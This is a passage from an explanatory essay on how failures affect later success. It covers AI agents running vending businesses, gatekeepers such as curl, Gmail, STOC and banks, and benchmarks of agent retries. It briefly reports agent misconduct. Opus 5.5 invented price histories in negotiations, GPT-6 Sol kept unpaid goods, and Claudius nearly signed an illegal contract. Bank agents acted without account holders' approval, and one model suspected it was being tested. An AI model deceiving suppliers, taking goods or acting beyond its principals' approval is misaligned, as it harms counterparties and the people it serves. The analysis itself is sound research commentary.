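| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 18 |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 | 0.07 |

Even the best models could probably do much better, since Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would earn roughly $63,000. Nobody appears to have tested that figure with a human player.

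Fable 5.2 came twelfth, although it is one of the strongest models overall. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and it paid 40% more for the same goods because it bargained poorly. It also recalled details of the original paper and suspected that a supplier's closure and customers' complaints were part of a test. According to 新智元, Andon Labs thinks reluctance to take risks explains only part of the poor result.

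### A real shop with human backers

Anthropic's *Project Vend* tried the idea in the company's San Francisco office. For about a month in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a shop made up of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Under its instructions, it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Staff from Andon Labs restocked the shop and, without telling Claudius, acted as its wholesaler.

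The shop lost money. An employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very heavy metal, and others wanted one too. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes would cost, and the shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large batch to sell at a loss. Claudius also let customers talk it into discounts and gave some goods away. It missed easy profits as well. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind.

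Claudius didn't reliably learn from these losses. After an employee pointed out that nearly all the customers qualified for the staff discount, it announced it would abolish discount codes, then brought them back within days. Each sale at a loss left it less money for the next purchase without making that purchase more likely to succeed.

A trader with no backer might have had to close, but this shop got a second phase. It used the newer Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5, with better tools and eventually more machines, including some in New York and London. Anthropic's report on that phase, *Project Vend* (2025), says that loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

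Several changes probably helped. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, and it was instructed to check costs and delivery times before making an offer. It could also collect payment before ordering, so a customer who backed out no longer left the shop with an unwanted cube, and the shop risked much less money on a special order. A second AI agent, acting as chief executive, had mixed results. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled.

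We can't tell how much each change contributed, because Anthropic kept adjusting the set-up during the trial and customers had grown tired of pressing for discounts. The better weeks also show only what the agents could earn with people ready to catch their mistakes. Claudius couldn't pay for goods itself, so a human checked every purchase. Staff stopped it from signing an illegal contract for onions at a fixed future price, and had to take back control after it announced that an employee had won an election for chief executive. Anthropic says that the agents needed a lot of human support, partly to get them out of trouble with customers.

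In a test in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom, reporters tried to get free goods out of a shop run by an AI. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the AI started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

### What the final balance measures

A final balance has an advantage over a score that counts successes because it includes the cost of failures along the way. If an agent wastes $200 in March, it has $200 less for April's orders. But the cost of a mistake depends heavily on when it happens.

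Suppose an agent earns 10% a week on its money until it has about $3,000, after which the single machine limits its profit to $300 a week. Starting with $500, it finishes the year with about $13,000. If it loses half its money on the first day, it takes seven or eight weeks longer to reach the limit and finishes with about $10,800. The $250 mistake costs it almost $2,200, whereas the same mistake on the last day would cost $250. Without the limit on profit, the early loss would halve the final balance. These growth rates are invented, but they show how two agents could each make the same error once and finish with very different balances.

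Early errors also seem common in long tasks. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Claude to trace where the error began in 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run. The runs mostly involved research questions, so the figure may be different for a business. Nobody has published a similar analysis of the Vending-Bench scores. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending benchmark, notes that final results alone reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed.

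Caution can raise an agent's balance in a short test and lower it in a long one. In the first Vending-Bench, one Sonnet run sold nothing and ended with $476, while GPT-4o sold 258 units on average and ended with an average of $335. Over a full year, the fees would have ruined an agent that did nothing, which is one reason to prefer the longer test. The same problem appears in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, where AI agents start their own businesses with real money. In early December 2026, all 15 businesses listed were making a loss, and their balances mainly showed how little each agent had spent. The smallest loss, $18, belonged to a business with no sales, while one with four sales had lost $177.

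Some of the money also comes from conduct that might hurt a real business later. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5 invented price histories when bargaining with suppliers and that GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. The final balance includes these gains like any others.

Luck matters as well, and five or six runs are too few to average it out. In the gambling example, a player with 10 units and a 55% chance on each bet goes broke 12% of the time, so the chance of going broke at least once in a test of five games is 47%. Two equally good players could therefore easily average 20 and 16 units.

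Andon Labs prints a range beside each score, such as $11,182 ± $2,094 for Opus 5, but doesn't make clear what the range represents. If it is the standard deviation of five runs, a conventional 95% interval for the model's true average is about $8,600 to $13,800. If it is the standard error of the average, the interval is about $5,400 to $17,000. Both calculations assume that results cluster evenly around the average, which would not hold if a few runs ended in bankruptcy.

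On either reading, Opus 5.5's lower score could be chance, provided its runs varied about as much as those of Opus 5. The $970 gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6 Astra is also too small to show which is better, though Astra's lead of almost $6,000 over Fable 5.2 is much harder to explain by chance. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many runs. One simulated year with GPT-6 Astra costs $810 in model fees, so going from five runs to 20 would raise the bill from about $4,000 to $16,000.

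## People and institutions that stop responding

People can remember a failed attempt and ignore later ones. A software maintainer who has read two worthless bug reports from the same sender may not open the third, even if it describes a serious flaw. The sender can still write as many reports as before, but they are less likely to be read.

### How two poor messages can end a conversation

Suppose a reader thinks a new sender is 50% likely to be serious, and that unserious senders write poor messages three times as often as serious ones. *Bayes' rule*, the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, is easiest to use with odds. The odds that the sender is serious start at 1:1, and each poor message divides them by three:

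1:1 → 1:3 → 1:9

Odds of 1:3 mean a 25% chance, and odds of 1:9 mean a 10% chance. If the reader ignores anyone below 20%, they stop opening the sender's messages after the second poor one.

The cut-off depends on the value of the reader's time. If a serious sender's message is worth five times as much as the time spent reading it, a message is worth reading only when its sender is at least 20% likely to be serious. If the reader gets busier and their time becomes twice as valuable, the cut-off rises to 40%, and one poor message from a new sender is enough to make the reader stop reading that sender's messages.

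A sender's record matters too. The table keeps the cut-off at 20% and varies the reader's first estimate.

| First estimate | After one poor message | After two | After three | After four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 10%, reader stops |
| 50% | 25% | 10%, reader stops | – | – |
| 25% | 10%, reader stops | – | – | – |

A reader who stops opening messages can't correct a wrong estimate of the sender. Suppose serious senders write poor messages 30% of the time and unserious ones 90% of the time. A good message is then seven times as likely to come from a serious sender (70% against 10%). A good third message would raise the reader's estimate that the sender is serious from 10% to 44%, but only if the reader opened it. By chance, 9% of serious senders would write two poor messages in a row and lose their reader.

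Suppose an honest AI agent's messages are good 40% of the time, and one good message is enough to succeed. Its chance of success is 40% on the first message, 40% on the second if the first fails, and zero after that, so its overall chance is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. A test that used a new reader for each of five messages would give a figure of 92%.

Real readers don't calculate like this, and the example treats every poor message as entirely new evidence. If the agent sends the same text twice by mistake, the second copy adds little to what the reader already knew about its quality.

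### Complaint rates in Gmail

Email providers calculate how often recipients report a sender's messages as spam. In its *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, Google asks anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts to keep that rate below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%. For someone sending 5,000 messages a day, those limits are about five and 15 complaints a day.

Spam complaint rates above 0.1% make a sender's messages less likely to reach the inbox, and rates of 0.3% or more do greater harm. Above 0.3%, the sender also loses access to Google's help with delivery problems until the rate has stayed below that level for seven consecutive days. Google doesn't promise that delivery itself will recover in that time.

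A sender who reaches the 5,000-message threshold even once permanently counts as a bulk sender, so an agent that sends one huge mailing can subject its company to the stricter rules.

Google also warns that a high spam rate hurts delivery of every type of message from the sender, which would include password resets and booking confirmations as well as advertising. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines*, companies that send email from the same IP address share its reputation. A careful company can therefore have trouble reaching its customers because of another company's mailings.

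### How careful senders lose their first attempt

In a *spillover*, one sender's failures lower the odds for others. This can happen even when the senders use different addresses, because a reader who knows nothing about a new sender has to judge them by earlier strangers.

Suppose 100 serious and 100 unserious people each send one message, and only the serious people's messages are worth reading. Half the messages are then worth reading. If AI tools let each unserious person send five, the share falls to 100 of 600, or 17%. That is below the 20% cut-off in the earlier example, so the reader stops opening messages from strangers. Even the first messages from the 100 serious people then go unread, although none of them wrote a poor message.

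Something similar happened at curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. From 2019, the project paid people to report security flaws, spending just over $100,000 on 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, explained why the payments would stop at the end of January 2026. The share of reports that described a real vulnerability had fallen from more than 15% in earlier years to less than 5% in 2025, so the maintainers had to read over 20 reports to find one.

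Stenberg blamed many worthless AI-written reports, worse reports from humans, and senders who exaggerated minor flaws. Stenberg also suggested that earlier researchers might already have found the easiest flaws, which would lower the confirmed share even if senders were as careful as before.

Ending the rewards also affected careful reporters. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* cites a Swedish news site, which said Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections. People had suggested charging a fee for each report, but Stenberg rejected this partly because it would deter some who had found real flaws.

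Over the same year, the number of reports to other open-source projects that paid rewards, such as Ruby and Rails, stayed flat or fell slightly. Stenberg suspected that money explained much of curl's trouble but couldn't say why curl had suffered more than the others.

### A closed door for good reports

In March 2026, curl returned to HackerOne, the reporting service it had left a month earlier, but without offering rewards (Stenberg, *curl security moves again*, 2026). The reports that followed were much better. According to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of an April post by Stenberg, the share of reports that were confirmed returned to about 15–16%.

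In *The pressure*, Stenberg also describes getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and spending almost every working day on them. Curl then refused all vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August, a break Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). Stenberg ignored one report that arrived by private email during the break, according to *What the bliss taught us* (2026).

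In the earlier example, the maintainers' opinion of the average sender had risen, but reading everything also took more work. Even an excellent report from a sender with no earlier failures had no chance of a reply in July, though the same report could succeed in August. The delay mattered little for a minor flaw, but it would have given attackers an extra month to find a serious one.

The project reopened on schedule and continued to receive reports. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes an email of 5 November in which Anthropic's automatic scanning service reported 45 supposed vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and found that three were not bugs at all. They found the remaining report completely wrong, since its proposed fix would have introduced the flaw it described.

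The reports were mostly accurate but overstated the importance of their findings. The curl project had asked for the scan, and Stenberg wrote that it would be reasonable to reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial. By leaving, the project could miss serious vulnerabilities, because an Anthropic researcher using the same scanner had earlier found one of curl's worst in a long time.

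Curl also can't ignore vulnerability reports. It has paying customers who expect secure releases, and if it refuses to register a real vulnerability in the public catalogue, the reporter can appeal and someone else may register it. Since 26 October it has instead asked people to report all but the most serious flaws in public, so that outsiders can help judge and fix them. It has also raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. Stenberg says that worthless AI reports have been practically gone since spring, and that the problem now is the very large number of good ones.

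### Conferences that ration attention

Academic conferences face the same shortage of readers. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers a year in 2025 and 2026. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* predicted 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules, because AI has made it much easier to write papers without understanding them. The committee therefore limited each author to five submissions.

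By STOC's count, the public list showed 1,665 papers in early November 2026. If each paper needs three readers, each of the committee's 99 members would have about 50 papers to read, compared with 24 in a year with 800 papers, although outside reviewers do some of the work. We don't know how many papers would have arrived without the per-author limit, which doesn't restrict how many people can submit.

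Authors also had to record a 20- to 30-minute video explaining their work. A paper with no video by 16 November counted as withdrawn, so the final number under review may be lower than 1,665. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

The video tests how serious authors are. Authors who understand their proof can explain it in an afternoon, which is much harder without that understanding, so a clear talk should considerably raise a reader's estimate of the proof. The video also puts some careful authors at a disadvantage, such as those who prove theorems well but speak badly.

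STOC 2027's other changes make it easier to look up an author's earlier failures. Authors' names are visible, and every submission is public, including those the committee will reject. Many conferences hide names from reviewers, which works partly like a reset because a reviewer can't hold last year's bad paper against its author. The STOC committee made the changes because it wanted authors to stand behind their work and submit finished papers.

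A group's poor reputation can also limit members who do good work. For 2027, ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, allows each author only one paper on which no author is qualified to review for the conference. According to ICLR's figures, about 20% of submissions in the previous round had no qualified reviewer among their authors. The organisers rejected a quarter of these without full review, and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers by authors on the reviewing committee. The limit applies to the whole group, although many of its papers were excellent.

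An unknown researcher with two excellent papers can therefore submit only one, because of what other unknown researchers submitted the year before. The researcher could get round the limit by adding a qualified reviewer as a co-author, but ICLR worries that this gives established researchers an incentive to lend their names to work they had no part in.

arXiv, a public archive where researchers post papers before peer review, has limited authors to two submissions a month since 1 October 2026. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap after a record 40,363 submissions in September, about twice as many as two years earlier. Rejected papers count towards the limit because they also take up moderators' time, The Insider reports. An author whose first submission is rejected therefore has only one left that month. According to IT之家's *AI 灌水稿激增* (2026),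 arXiv's Thomas Dietterich attributes much of the burden to a small share of authors, whose weak papers delay good ones by days or weeks.

### Banks and outside agents

Banks now deny some AI agents a first attempt because of what the banks fear or have seen from other agents. These agents log in to customers' accounts with the customers' own passwords. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* describes how four US institutions responded in October 2026.

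| Institution | Response to outside agents |
|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Doesn't allow them to act inside customer accounts |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks 10 to 20 attempts a week to move clients' money |
| Citigroup | Doesn't allow them to log in or make transactions directly |
| Wells Fargo | Allows them at the customer's own risk, under terms that took effect on 24 November |

In November, Citi made customers responsible for anything an AI agent does with access they have granted, and PNC and Citizens adopted similar terms, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*.

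CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* relays Axios's reporting that the agents were mostly following customers' instructions, but without the bank's permission. Axios also found some that appeared to act on their own, for instance by phoning a bank with a complaint the account holder hadn't approved. Morgan Stanley told Axios it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms, but IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* reports, citing Axios's sources, that the bank had begun blocking outside agents.

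Banks have a financial reason to block even a flawless agent, so not all of this is banks learning from failures. They could lose deposits if agents automatically move customers' savings to accounts that pay more interest, and one estimate cited by National Law Review puts the possible cost at $47 billion a year.

The banks' security concern explains why careful agents can't easily earn an exception. An agent that uses the customer's password looks like the customer to the bank's systems, so the bank can't build up a record of which agents behave well. Meta, whose assistant Muse is among those blocked, is developing a way for agents to identify themselves. For now, JPMorgan, Schwab and Citi favour connections that let software read balances but not move money. An agent may therefore succeed at checking a balance but fail on its first try at paying a bill, even if it did both well on a simulated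 bank.

### Bargaining with a seller who can leave

In a negotiation, a failed offer can make the other side walk away. Suppose a buyer values an item at $100. The buyer doesn't know the seller's lowest acceptable price, which has a one in four chance of being $60 and is otherwise $80. An opening offer of $80 always succeeds and leaves the buyer $20 better off.

The buyer could instead offer $60 first, which gains $40 if the seller accepts. If the seller refuses, the buyer can raise the offer to $80, provided the seller is still there. Let w be the chance that a seller who refuses also walks away. The buyer's average gain is then

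¼ × $40 + ¾ × (1 − w) × $20 = $25 − $15w

| Chance that a refusal ends the talks | Share of negotiations that end in a deal | Average gain from opening at $60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | $25.00 |
| 33% | 75% | $20.00 |
| 50% | 63% | $17.50 |
| 100% | 25% | $10.00 |

A test that brings the seller back after every refusal covers only the case in the first row. In that test, an agent that opens low would beat one that opens at $80, by $25 to $20, but the agent that opens at $80 does better against sellers who leave half the time.

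When half of the refusing sellers leave, the first offer succeeds 25% of the time and the second 50%, counting the sellers who left as failures. The rate doubles because the buyer learns from the refusal that the price has to be $80. If no sellers had left, it would have reached 100%. So neither a rise nor a fall in the success rate is enough to show whether failures did damage.

The example leaves out what the seller learns. A jump from $60 to $80 suggests that the buyer can afford more, and a seller who stays may hold out for $90. An agent that bargains with the same supplier every week would also carry its reputation from one negotiation into the next.

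### When a second approach works

A good second message can more than make up for a poor first one, provided it arrives before the reader stops reading. In the earlier example, the poor message lowers the reader's estimate from 50% to 25%, and the good one then raises it to 70%.

This affects how carefully an agent should check each message. Suppose its quick messages are good 40% of the time and its carefully checked ones 70% of the time. At least one of two quick messages will be good 64% of the time. If the agent checks the second one carefully, the chance rises to 1 − 0.6 × 0.3, or 82%. With unlimited readers, the extra care might not be worth the time, since the agent could send more quick messages instead.

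Reporters can object to the curl maintainers' rating of a flaw, and Stenberg says the project can reassess if the argument is reasonable and convincing. In *Do excellent vulnerability reports* (2026), he asks senders to make reports as easy as possible for the few overloaded people who handle them, and adds that it rarely matters whether a person or an AI found the problem. Resending the same long text more insistently gives the maintainers extra work and no new reason to agree.

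AI-assisted reports as a group recovered in the same way. They helped end curl's reward program in January, but by April they were regularly identifying real flaws. When someone asked online what curl had changed, Stenberg appears to have replied from his account, bagder, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

That recovery was possible because curl's maintainers kept a channel open for most of the year and kept reading what arrived. It doesn't show that individual senders won back the maintainers' trust. In January, the project's stated policy was to ban anyone who submitted worthless AI reports, so a person who sent one then might have had a good report refused in April.

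## Whether AI agents do worse after a failed run

An agent can have a lower success rate on retries even if failing did not make it worse. Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks in the first round, then retries the other 50 and solves only 9 (18%). The earlier failures may have hurt the retries, perhaps by leaving broken files behind, but an agent that gets a full reset before every attempt and remembers nothing can produce exactly the same results.

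This happens if half the tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of success on every attempt, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The agent solves most of the easy tasks in the first round, so most of the tasks left for the second round are hard. The table gives the average results.

| Round | Easy tasks left | Hard tasks left | Share solved in this round | Share solved so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
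| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 5 | 45 | 18% | 59% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 40.5 | 11% | 63.5% |

Anyone who applied the first round's 50% to every task would expect 87.5% after three rounds (1 − 0.5³), instead of 63.5%. The pass@k estimate in the first section avoids this mistake because researchers calculate it for each task before averaging.

In this example, the chance of success on any given task never changed. The average fell because the mix of easier and harder tasks differed from round to round, like the mix of users who had mistyped their passwords and users who had forgotten them. A lasting effect would have changed the odds on the same task.

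### Heckman's urns

Economists met the same problem in studies of unemployment. People who have been unemployed are more likely to be unemployed again, and Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, gives two possible reasons. Unemployment may itself harm people's later prospects, for instance because they miss out on work experience, which Heckman calls *true state dependence*. Or people may differ in lasting ways that the data don't record, so that those with poor prospects were more likely to be unemployed both before and now, which he calls *spurious state dependence*. A temporary job scheme would have a long-term benefit only in the first case.

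Heckman illustrates this with urns. Each person repeatedly draws a ball from their own urn, and a red ball means the event happens. In one version, the urns contain different shares of red balls, and each ball goes back after the draw. In another, all the urns start out the same, but drawing a red ball adds more red ones. In both versions, people who have drawn red before are more likely to draw it again, but the earlier draw changes their odds only in the second.

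For AI agents, each urn represents a task, and drawing a red ball represents a failure. The first version describes tasks that differ in difficulty, and the second describes failures that have a lasting effect on later attempts. Heckman also describes urns whose contents change at random, regardless of what the person draws. Agents can face this too, for example if a website gets slower between attempts for unrelated reasons.

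To tell these explanations apart, researchers need a record of each person's history over time, not just a count of how often each person experienced an event. They must also allow for differences between people. Heckman found that past employment made later employment more likely for married women past their childbearing years, but that poor methods of allowing for these differences greatly overstated the effect.

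Testers can run an AI agent's second attempts at the same task with and without a reset, so a different mix of easy and hard tasks can't explain a difference in the average results. This makes their job easier than that of economists studying job loss, who can't return people to their situation before the loss.

### A model of failures that stay in the conversation

In *Why Retrying Fails*, Yang (2026) proposes a mathematical model in which agents do worse after a failure. A language model works from its *context*, the text it receives at each step, which usually includes its earlier commands and their results. If an agent tries again in the same conversation, the failed attempt stays in its context, and the agent may repeat its mistakes or build on them, which Yang calls contamination.

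In the model, a task has T steps, and an attempt succeeds only if every step does. Each step fails with probability ε₀ on the first attempt and with a higher probability, ε₁, on all later ones. The chance that a whole attempt succeeds is therefore p₀ = (1 − ε₀)^T at first and p₁ = (1 − ε₁)^T after a failure. In terms of the conditional success rates used earlier, h_1 is p₀ and all later rates are p₁, so

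chance of success within K attempts = 1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)^(K−1)

Yang tests this on results from Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report*, which describes a commercial coding agent. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems from open-source projects. The agent solved 76.1% of them on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If every attempt had an independent 76.1% chance of success on every task, the agent would have solved 98.6% within three.

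If p₀ is 76.1%, p₁ must be 11.3% to match the 81.2%. With eight steps per task, as Yang assumes, the error rate per step rises sevenfold after a failure, from 3.4% to 23.9%. Yang reports that the model fits the data with an error below 0.001, while assuming independence gives an error of 17.4 percentage points.

The close fit isn't evidence for the model, because Yang chose one free number to match one result. Any three-attempt score from 76.1% to 98.6% would have fit equally well. Results for more attempts wouldn't determine whether the model is right either, as the table shows.

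| Explanation | One attempt | Two | Three | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task has a 76.1% chance on every attempt | 76.1% | 94.3% | 98.6% | Almost 100% |
| Failures do damage (Yang's model) | 76.1% | 78.8% | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| No damage: the agent always solves 73% of tasks and has an 11.3% chance on the rest | 76.1% | 78.8% | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| No damage: the agent has a 93.7% chance on 81.2% of tasks and never solves the rest | 76.1% | 80.9% | 81.2% | 81.2% |

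The second and third rows match each other for any number of attempts. In the third, only hard tasks remain after the first attempt, so every later attempt has an 11.3% chance of success, as in Yang's model. A score for two attempts could help rule out the last row, but Verdent reports only the scores for one and three.

It's also unclear whether the model describes what Verdent did. Verdent says the agent had up to three consecutive attempts at each problem, and compares this with developers who experiment and undo their changes. The report doesn't say whether failed attempts stayed in the context.

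Yang gives figures for two other coding agents that started afresh each time. USEagent solved 33.2% of tasks on one attempt and 49.5% within five, while OpenHands solved 26.8% and 44.1%. If attempts were independent, the agents would have solved 86.7% and 79.0% within five, so the shortfalls are 37 and 35 percentage points. These are about twice as large as Verdent's, but the two agents had two more attempts, which leaves more room for a shortfall. Yang attributes the shortfalls to differences in difficulty between tasks.

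Fitting the contamination formula to USEagent's results would give a p₁ of 6.8%, as if the first failure had cut the agent's chances to a fifth of their earlier level. But no failed attempt remained in USEagent's context. Since the formula would indicate contamination where there was none, it can't show that contamination caused Verdent's shortfall.

Yang's advice to always clear the context before retrying has the same weakness. It follows from the assumption that every failure lowers the odds of success, but some agents learn from error messages.

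### Continuing, restarting or going back

Experiments that change what the agent keeps after a failure give better evidence. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of continuing after a rejected solution on 82 engineering tasks. Each task had 5 to 12 requirements, and the agent worked on all of them in the same folder of files, called the *workspace*. After each submission, an automatic checker described the first unmet requirement. A run ended when the agent succeeded or five submissions in a row failed at the same requirement.

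The three main strategies were:

- **Continue:** the agent keeps its files and its conversation.
- **Restart:** the agent gets the original files and a new conversation, along with a log of its earlier failures.
- **Rewind:** the agent picks an earlier point in its own run. Its files and conversation return to that point, and it takes along a note about what went wrong.

| Test | Continue | Restart | Rewind |
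|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, 82 tasks | 62.2% | 78.0% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, 82 tasks | 33.7% | 43.1% | 51.2% |
| GPT-5.4, Terminal-Bench 2.0 (89 tasks) | 78.7% | 70.8% | 83.1% |

The strategies were tested on the same tasks, so differences in task difficulty can't explain the differences within a row. On the 82 tasks, going back to an earlier state clearly helped. In one run, GPT-5.4 mini repaired a software library and then used a wrong setting in another program, which overwrote six test files it was supposed to preserve. When it continued from there, it created replacement files whose contents didn't match the originals. Each restart restored the original files but undid the library repair, and the model still hadn't finished after 26 restarts. When it could rewind, it returned to just before the mistake, kept the repair and completed the task.

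These tasks probably make rewinding look more useful than it usually is. Meeting one requirement could undo another, and many tasks involved operations that ordinary tools can't reverse. Runs had no limit on steps or time, so part of the gain from restarting may have come from doing more work.

On Terminal-Bench, which Zhuang and colleagues didn't build for this purpose, agents solved 63 tasks by restarting, 70 by continuing and 74 by rewinding. A restart discards good work along with the bad. Rewinding's lead of four tasks over continuing could be chance. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports that, in 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, scores from single runs varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The random variation is probably larger on Terminal-Bench, which has fewer tasks.

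An attempt to prevent the damage lowered GPT-5.4's success rate on the 82 tasks to 34.1%. A small separate model checked every action and blocked those it classified as unsafe. In one case, it sensibly stopped the agent from rewriting a reference file that the agent had been told to leave alone, but overall the blocks did far more harm than good.

The best evidence in the study comes from 50 runs that had already failed under the first strategy. Zhuang and colleagues made two copies of each, with the same files and conversation, and told the agent in both to try a different approach, but only one could rewind. The agents that could rewind completed 15 of the 50 tasks, compared with 4 for those that had to continue. Some of these failures had therefore left the agent in a state that was hard, though not necessarily impossible, to repair.

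But 35 of the 50 tasks remained unsolved even with rewinding. Some may have been too hard for GPT-5.4, and in others it may have gone back to the wrong point. The test also didn't include starting from scratch, so it didn't measure how often a full reset would have worked on the same tasks.

### Losing good work in a reset

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LongDS-Bench*, studied another kind of leftover, the results that an agent has calculated and stored. Their 68 tasks are data-analysis sessions with an average of 33 requests each. The agent's variables and intermediate results carry over from one request to the next, so an early mistake can spoil later answers. Accuracy fell by almost 47 percentage points between the first and last tenths of a session. Later requests are also harder because they depend on more of the earlier work, so inherited errors explain only part of the fall.

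Xu and colleagues tested the effect of a reset by clearing GPT-5.4's stored results once during each session. They left the conversation intact, so the agent could rebuild what it needed from the record of earlier requests. They then compared its later answers with those from an uninterrupted run on the same requests. The reset helped slightly in sessions where the uninterrupted run had scored below 70%, but did considerable harm in those where it had scored above 70%. They concluded that a reset removes accumulated errors but also destroys useful work.

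That's plausible, but grouping the sessions by their score without a reset would produce part of this pattern by itself, through *regression to the mean*. Suppose the reset has no effect, and every session is equally likely to score 40% or 60%, with or without it. The sessions that scored 40% without a reset will average 50% with one, and so will those that scored 60%. The reset will therefore seem to help weak sessions and harm strong ones.

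Grouping the sessions by the results of a separate run would remove the problem. As it stands, the small gains in weaker sessions could be luck. The harm in strong sessions was much larger, so some of it is probably real.

Another way to reduce the influence of difficulty is to choose only tasks that the agent normally solves. Panigrahy, Abkin and colleagues (2026) did this in their study of energy use, *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents*. They included a task only if the agent succeeded in three out of three attempts, then made one tool call fail late in each run. The failure did not damage the tools' data, and the tool worked again afterwards. The agent, based on the open model Qwen3 30B, recovered in one of four ways.

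| What happened after the failure | Runs completed correctly | Energy per correct run (joules) |
|---|---|---|
| Started the whole task again | 28 of 30 | 1,833 |
| Went back to the start of the interrupted request | 27 of 30 | 1,439 |
| Carried on with an error notice and a description of the tools' actual state | 26 of 30 | 1,543 |
| Carried on with only an error notice | 24 of 30 | 1,510 |

In separate runs without an artificial failure, the agent succeeded 84 times out of 90, or 93%. After a failure, it succeeded at the same rate when it started again, but only 80% of the time when it carried on with just an error notice. The interruption may have confused the agent even though it didn't damage the data. With 30 runs in each group, though, a gap of four successes could easily be chance.

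The energy figures, which include failed runs, show that restarting isn't always the best choice, even when it has the highest success rate. After late failures, repeating the whole task used more energy than the extra successes saved. After early failures, when there was little work to repeat, restarting used 22% less energy per correct run than carrying on.

### Notes about earlier failures

An agent can also carry information over from a failed attempt after its files are restored. *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gave agents up to six attempts at each task, with a full reset before each one. Some agents had no memory of earlier attempts, while others received notes that a language model had written about their failures. All versions of an agent shared the same first attempt at each task and differed only from the second onward.

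The study tested agents on MiniWoB, a set of small jobs on simple web pages, and WebShop, where the agent has to find and buy a suitable product in a simulated shop. Of the three methods of keeping notes, Reflexion saves a comment after each failure, Dynamic Cheatsheet rewrites a single sheet of advice, and ACE adds to a list of advice. The study used adapted versions of the last two. The table gives the share of tasks solved within six attempts.

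| Tasks and model | No notes | Reflexion | Dynamic Cheatsheet | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 88.9% | 85.8% | 89.4% |
| MiniWoB, GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5% | 85.9% | 81.6% | 84.5% |
| MiniWoB, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5% | 81.2% | 79.2% | 82.7% |
| WebShop, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45% | 51% | 46% | 59% |
| WebShop, GPT-5.4 nano | 39% | 55% | 45% | 50% |
| WebShop, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 50% | 46% | 39% | 45% |

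Every method helped in some rows and hurt in others. Many of the differences are small, but at least two large ones are statistically clear. On WebShop, Reflexion raised GPT-5.4 nano's success rate by 16 percentage points, while Dynamic Cheatsheet lowered GLM's by 11.

Notes can hurt by keeping the agent focused on the wrong solution. In one WebShop task, an agent with notes failed all six attempts, while the same agent without notes looked at a different product and succeeded on its second attempt. Bai and colleagues also tried asking the model to divide its remaining attempts between different approaches. This worked better than having no notes in all six comparisons, by 1.6 to 17 percentage points, although the gains with GLM could be due to chance.

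A further experiment tested an older model, GPT-4o mini, on 100 questions from HotPotQA, which require combining several facts. The agent without notes answered 36% correctly on the first attempt and 50% within five attempts. If every question had a 36% chance of being answered correctly on each attempt, the agent would have answered 89% within five (1 − 0.64⁵). Since the agent kept no memory of earlier attempts, the shortfall must come from differences between the questions. When the agent was always shown the notes, it answered 49% within five attempts.

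On 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation, the agent's scores were also close, at 76.1% with notes and 74.6% without. But with notes it solved 15 tasks that it missed without them, and missed 13 that it solved without them. Two runs without notes would also have differed on some tasks, so the notes don't explain all of these differences. The agent scored highest, at 81.3%, when it saw the notes before only about three quarters of its later attempts.

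### Repeating the same mistake on a clean board

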